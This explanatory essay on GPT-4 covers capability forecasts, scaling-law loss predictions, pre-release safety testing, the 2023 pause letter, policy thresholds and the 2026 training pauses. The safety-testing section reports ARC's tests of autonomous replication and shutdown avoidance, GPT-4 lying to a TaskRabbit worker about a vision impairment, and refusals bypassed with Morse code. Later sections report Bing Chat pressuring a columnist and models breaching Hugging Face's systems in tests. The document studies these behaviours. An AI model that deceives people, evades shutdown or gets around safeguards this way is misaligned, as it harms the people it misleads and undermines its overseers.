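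His forecasts a year later were more accurate. In mid-2022 he published probability distributions for the best MMLU and MATH scores in July 2023. The best MMLU score, which was GPT-4's, fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 66% chance to a score no higher than that. The best MATH score fell at the 41st percentile. Both results were close enough to the middle of his range to count as hits, but two results are too few to establish that his forecasts were reliable.

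Most AI researchers did not adjust as fast. In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed hundreds of them on when AI would reach various milestones. Alexander had the answers graded by three judges, who concluded that ChatGPT had reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. Respondents to a similar survey in 2016 had done better. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, whereas the 2022 respondents expected it in 2025. Alexander suspects that people say "a few years away" for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever year it is.

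After GPT-4's release, Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built an online quiz to test how well people understood the model. Players gave a probability that the launch version had answered each question correctly. This format avoids the vagueness of Marcus's and nostalgebraist's predictions because each of the model's answers is either right or wrong.

### OpenAI's own forecast

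OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of much smaller models. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers. Compute (C) is given as a share of GPT-4's total, and each row has a hundred times as much as the one above.

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 2.091 | |
| 10^-6 | 1.755 | 0.336 |
| 10^-4 | 1.522 | 0.233 |
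| 10^-2 | 1.36 (predicted) | 0.16 |
| 1 (GPT-4) | 1.25 (predicted) | 0.11 |

Only the first three losses are measurements. Subtracting one loss from another cancels the constant c, so the drops depend only on the term aC^b. Multiplying compute by 100 multiplies that term by 100^b, so each drop is the same fraction of the previous one, here 0.233/0.336, or about 0.69. Two more drops at this ratio bring the loss to about 1.25 at full compute. The constants that fit these losses are a = 0.25, b = −0.08 and c = 1.

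The constant c strongly affects the forecast. Someone who left it out and assumed that the loss itself shrank by a fixed fraction would apply the last ratio, 1.522/1.755, twice and predict a loss of about 1.14. Results from small models alone can support quite different forecasts for a large one, so it counts in OpenAI's favour that it made its prediction without using partial results from the full run.

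Loss does not tell a user what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems. It used runs with up to one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and a related formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side shrinks as models improve, reaching zero for a model that solves every problem on every attempt. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally.

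For its forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method was therefore least useful for predicting whether a larger model will do something that smaller ones never manage, which is the most important question for safety.

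Some trends also reversed. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, apparently because they judged by the outcome. GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for more of them before training future large models.

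### The loss data of 2026

More than three years later, Pachocki (2026), by then OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record, including GPT-4's loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that developers could use it in setting shared safety limits. On OpenAI's current test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and an unnamed newer model about 0.76, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the newer model about 47%.

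In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws suggest that steady growth in compute should instead slow the decline gradually, because each hundredfold increase in compute produces a smaller drop than the last, as the table above shows.

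The formula may still hold despite this, because it describes models trained by one method, and a better method would have a different curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That fits the long flat stretch before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

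Part of that flatness could come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss would understate the progress after GPT-4. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026, which came well after it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

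Loss is also a less complete guide to ability now than it was for GPT-4, whose exam results came mostly from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect later reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

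## Safety testing, the pause letter and the rules that followed

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models, but it had no similar way to predict what harm people might do with the model, so it had to test for that.

### Testing before release

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and nuclear risk. Their job was red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully. They worked on early versions, some with few safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to decide which behaviors to measure and train away. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that these testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

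According to the system card, the safety work before launch took six months. A version that circulated in March 2023 said eight months, slightly longer than the time between the end of training and the release. Some of the work had started before training ended, on unfinished versions of the model.

Testers found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given background on the target. One tester connected it to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool, and it found substitutes for a leukaemia drug that were available to buy. OpenAI warned that the same approach could work for dangerous compounds.

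OpenAI's best-known safety figure is that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The reduction is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 50 requests out of 100, GPT-4 would have complied with nine. The figure is OpenAI's own, though some accounts credit it to an outside evaluator. It is also a poor guide to how GPT-4 responds to determined users, and OpenAI described the model's safeguards as brittle in some cases. For example, according to a later revision of the system card, GPT-4 would in some circumstances help users generate images from requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

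OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. ARC wanted to know whether the model could keep running without its developer by making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested the model on some of the tasks this would require, such as setting up a language model on a new server or getting people to do small jobs online. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

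ARC could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the released version. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, wrote at the time that the tests were not yet convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities and were best seen as practice. The conclusion was still probably right, but METR's later estimate that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes is better evidence for it than the original tests.

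In one of ARC's tests, which became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Vice and other outlets reported that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker. Melanie Mitchell, one of the creators of ConceptARC, objected that people seemed to have given the model much more direction and many more hints than the system card or the press had described. If she is right, the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 would plan a deception unprompted, though it still shows that the model could produce a plausible lie when a task called for one.

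### The forecast of a race

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push AI companies into a race in which safety standards fell. It recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch might affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months, or publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce the racing. OpenAI published no probabilities or effect sizes, so nobody can score these forecasts the way Metaculus scores its own.

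OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March anyway, with a livestreamed demonstration and a list of companies already using it. In the system card, it noted that quiet publicity has a limited effect when anyone can try a release's new abilities. That is fair, but it doesn't address the forecast about delay. A better answer would have been that Microsoft had already made GPT-4 available to the public through Bing, so by March a delay would have held back the name and the API more than the model.

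### The pause letter

The best-known call for delay came from outside the company, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March 2023 and became news a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, starting immediately. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange this quickly.

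The letter would have let GPT-4 stay on sale and companies keep improving existing systems, so its request was narrower than many people assumed. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would enforce them, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The signers argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They feared a flood of propaganda, the loss of jobs and, eventually, the loss of human control. To support their claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, they cited Microsoft's "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical report, both from companies with a commercial interest in GPT-4. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training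 future systems might become important "at some point", and argued that this point had come.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The signers included the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Gary Marcus, and the chief executive of Metaculus. The institute's list of prominent signers includes three researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory but nobody identified as an OpenAI employee.

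Many critics thought a pause could not work. Fortune noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify one. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. The institute suggested using training compute, which inspectors could have measured, as a stand-in for a system's power. But OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's compute secret, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have known whether its own training run used more.

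The institute also pointed to technologies that society had held back before, such as human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. These precedents are encouraging, but companies were not competing to sell human cloning to millions of customers, as they were with AI.

Other critics objected that the letter dwelt on a science-fiction future and neglected harm that companies were already doing. They included Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the harms of language models, which the letter cited in its first footnote. Gebru's group wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, which OpenAI had just declined to do for GPT-4. The letter also called for liability for harm, outside audits and labels on synthetic content, all of which would help with present problems, but the pause itself would have done nothing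 about models already in use. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt.

No major laboratory announced a pause in the six months that followed. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and when the model launched in December, Google reported a higher MMLU score than GPT-4's. Musk had signed the letter, but he bought thousands of AI chips and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI came closest to what the signers wanted, though not because they had asked. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, while it continued to add to GPT-4.

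### GPT-4 as a line in policy

Governments responded to the wider alarm about AI, and some used GPT-4 as the threshold for new duties. The official texts mention GPT-4 less often than later summaries suggest.

| Document or event | Date | GPT-4 in the text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | Named in testimony | Led to no licensing law |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | Not named | Never had legal force |
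| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | Named | Never had legal force |
| US executive order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Not named; threshold of 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | Not named; threshold of 10^25 FLOP | In force |

At the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it and had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. He proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. He said that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he preferred thresholds based on what a model could do.

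The statement on extinction risk came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Altman had not signed the pause letter, but the statement did not commit its signers to any action.

The voluntary commitments are the clearest case of GPT-4 being used as a reference point. Seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect unreleased weights and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful" than any then on the market, and the text lists GPT-4 first among its examples of released models. The pause letter had used almost the same threshold, but called for a halt rather than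 testing. Neither document defined "more powerful". The companies promised to keep to the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and OpenAI still cited them when it published its system card for GPT-4o.

President Biden's executive order replaced this vague comparison with a number. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and report how they protected its weights and how it did in red-teaming. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23. GPT-4's estimated compute is about a fifth of the general threshold, so the order would not have covered a repeat of its training run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California used the same figure in its law on the largest models, which took effect in January 2026.

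Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. GPT-4's estimated compute is about twice the threshold. The Act does not mention GPT-4, but the European Commission said in a December 2023 Q&A that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, and gave GPT-4 as an example.

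These EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI shut down GPT-4, the best-known model above the EU threshold, ten months before it would have had to comply.

### How much of the surge was due to GPT-4

ChatGPT came out three and a half months before GPT-4. It was free and was the first language model that most people tried. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a statement that ChatGPT had written, read in an imitation of his voice. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, not GPT-4, at the end of March. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and its member states had added provisions on general-purpose AI to their draft by December 2022.

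Bing Chat's effect is harder to attribute because it ran on an early version of GPT-4, which was therefore partly responsible. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story alarmed many people who had thought ChatGPT was merely clever.

GPT-4 under its own name had more influence on specialists. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said the new models, GPT-4 above all, had convinced him that machines would become much smarter than he had expected. Altman had also shown GPT-4 to members of Congress in January, before its release.

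ChatGPT probably accounts for most of the public and political attention to AI in 2023. Hearings on AI would very likely have taken place that year even if OpenAI had held GPT-4 back, and the EU would still have had to decide what to do about general-purpose models. The pause letter depended more on GPT-4, using it both as evidence and as the threshold for its proposed pause. Without GPT-4, the case for a pause would have been weaker that spring.

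### The pauses of 2026

Leading laboratories eventually paused some training. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after several of its models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The incidents also prompted a new open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI both signed it. In 2023 calls for a slowdown had come mostly from people outside these companies.

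On 30 November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a further delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

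Anthropic's six-week pause resembles the 2023 request more closely than the summer's pauses do, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong and held back the training of a new generation of models. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months requested in 2023, only one company was involved, and Anthropic set its own standard for when to resume. The 2023 signers wanted every leading laboratory to stop, under rules that outsiders audited. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument helps explain why no company was willing to stop alone for six months in 2023.

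Anthropic had said in June that a wider pause would need participation from all the leading laboratories and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is modest evidence against that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a more lasting objection after the summer's pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

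The 2023 letter gave no method for verifying a pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the proposals for legislation in Amodei's new essay include outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see whether a training run had stopped.
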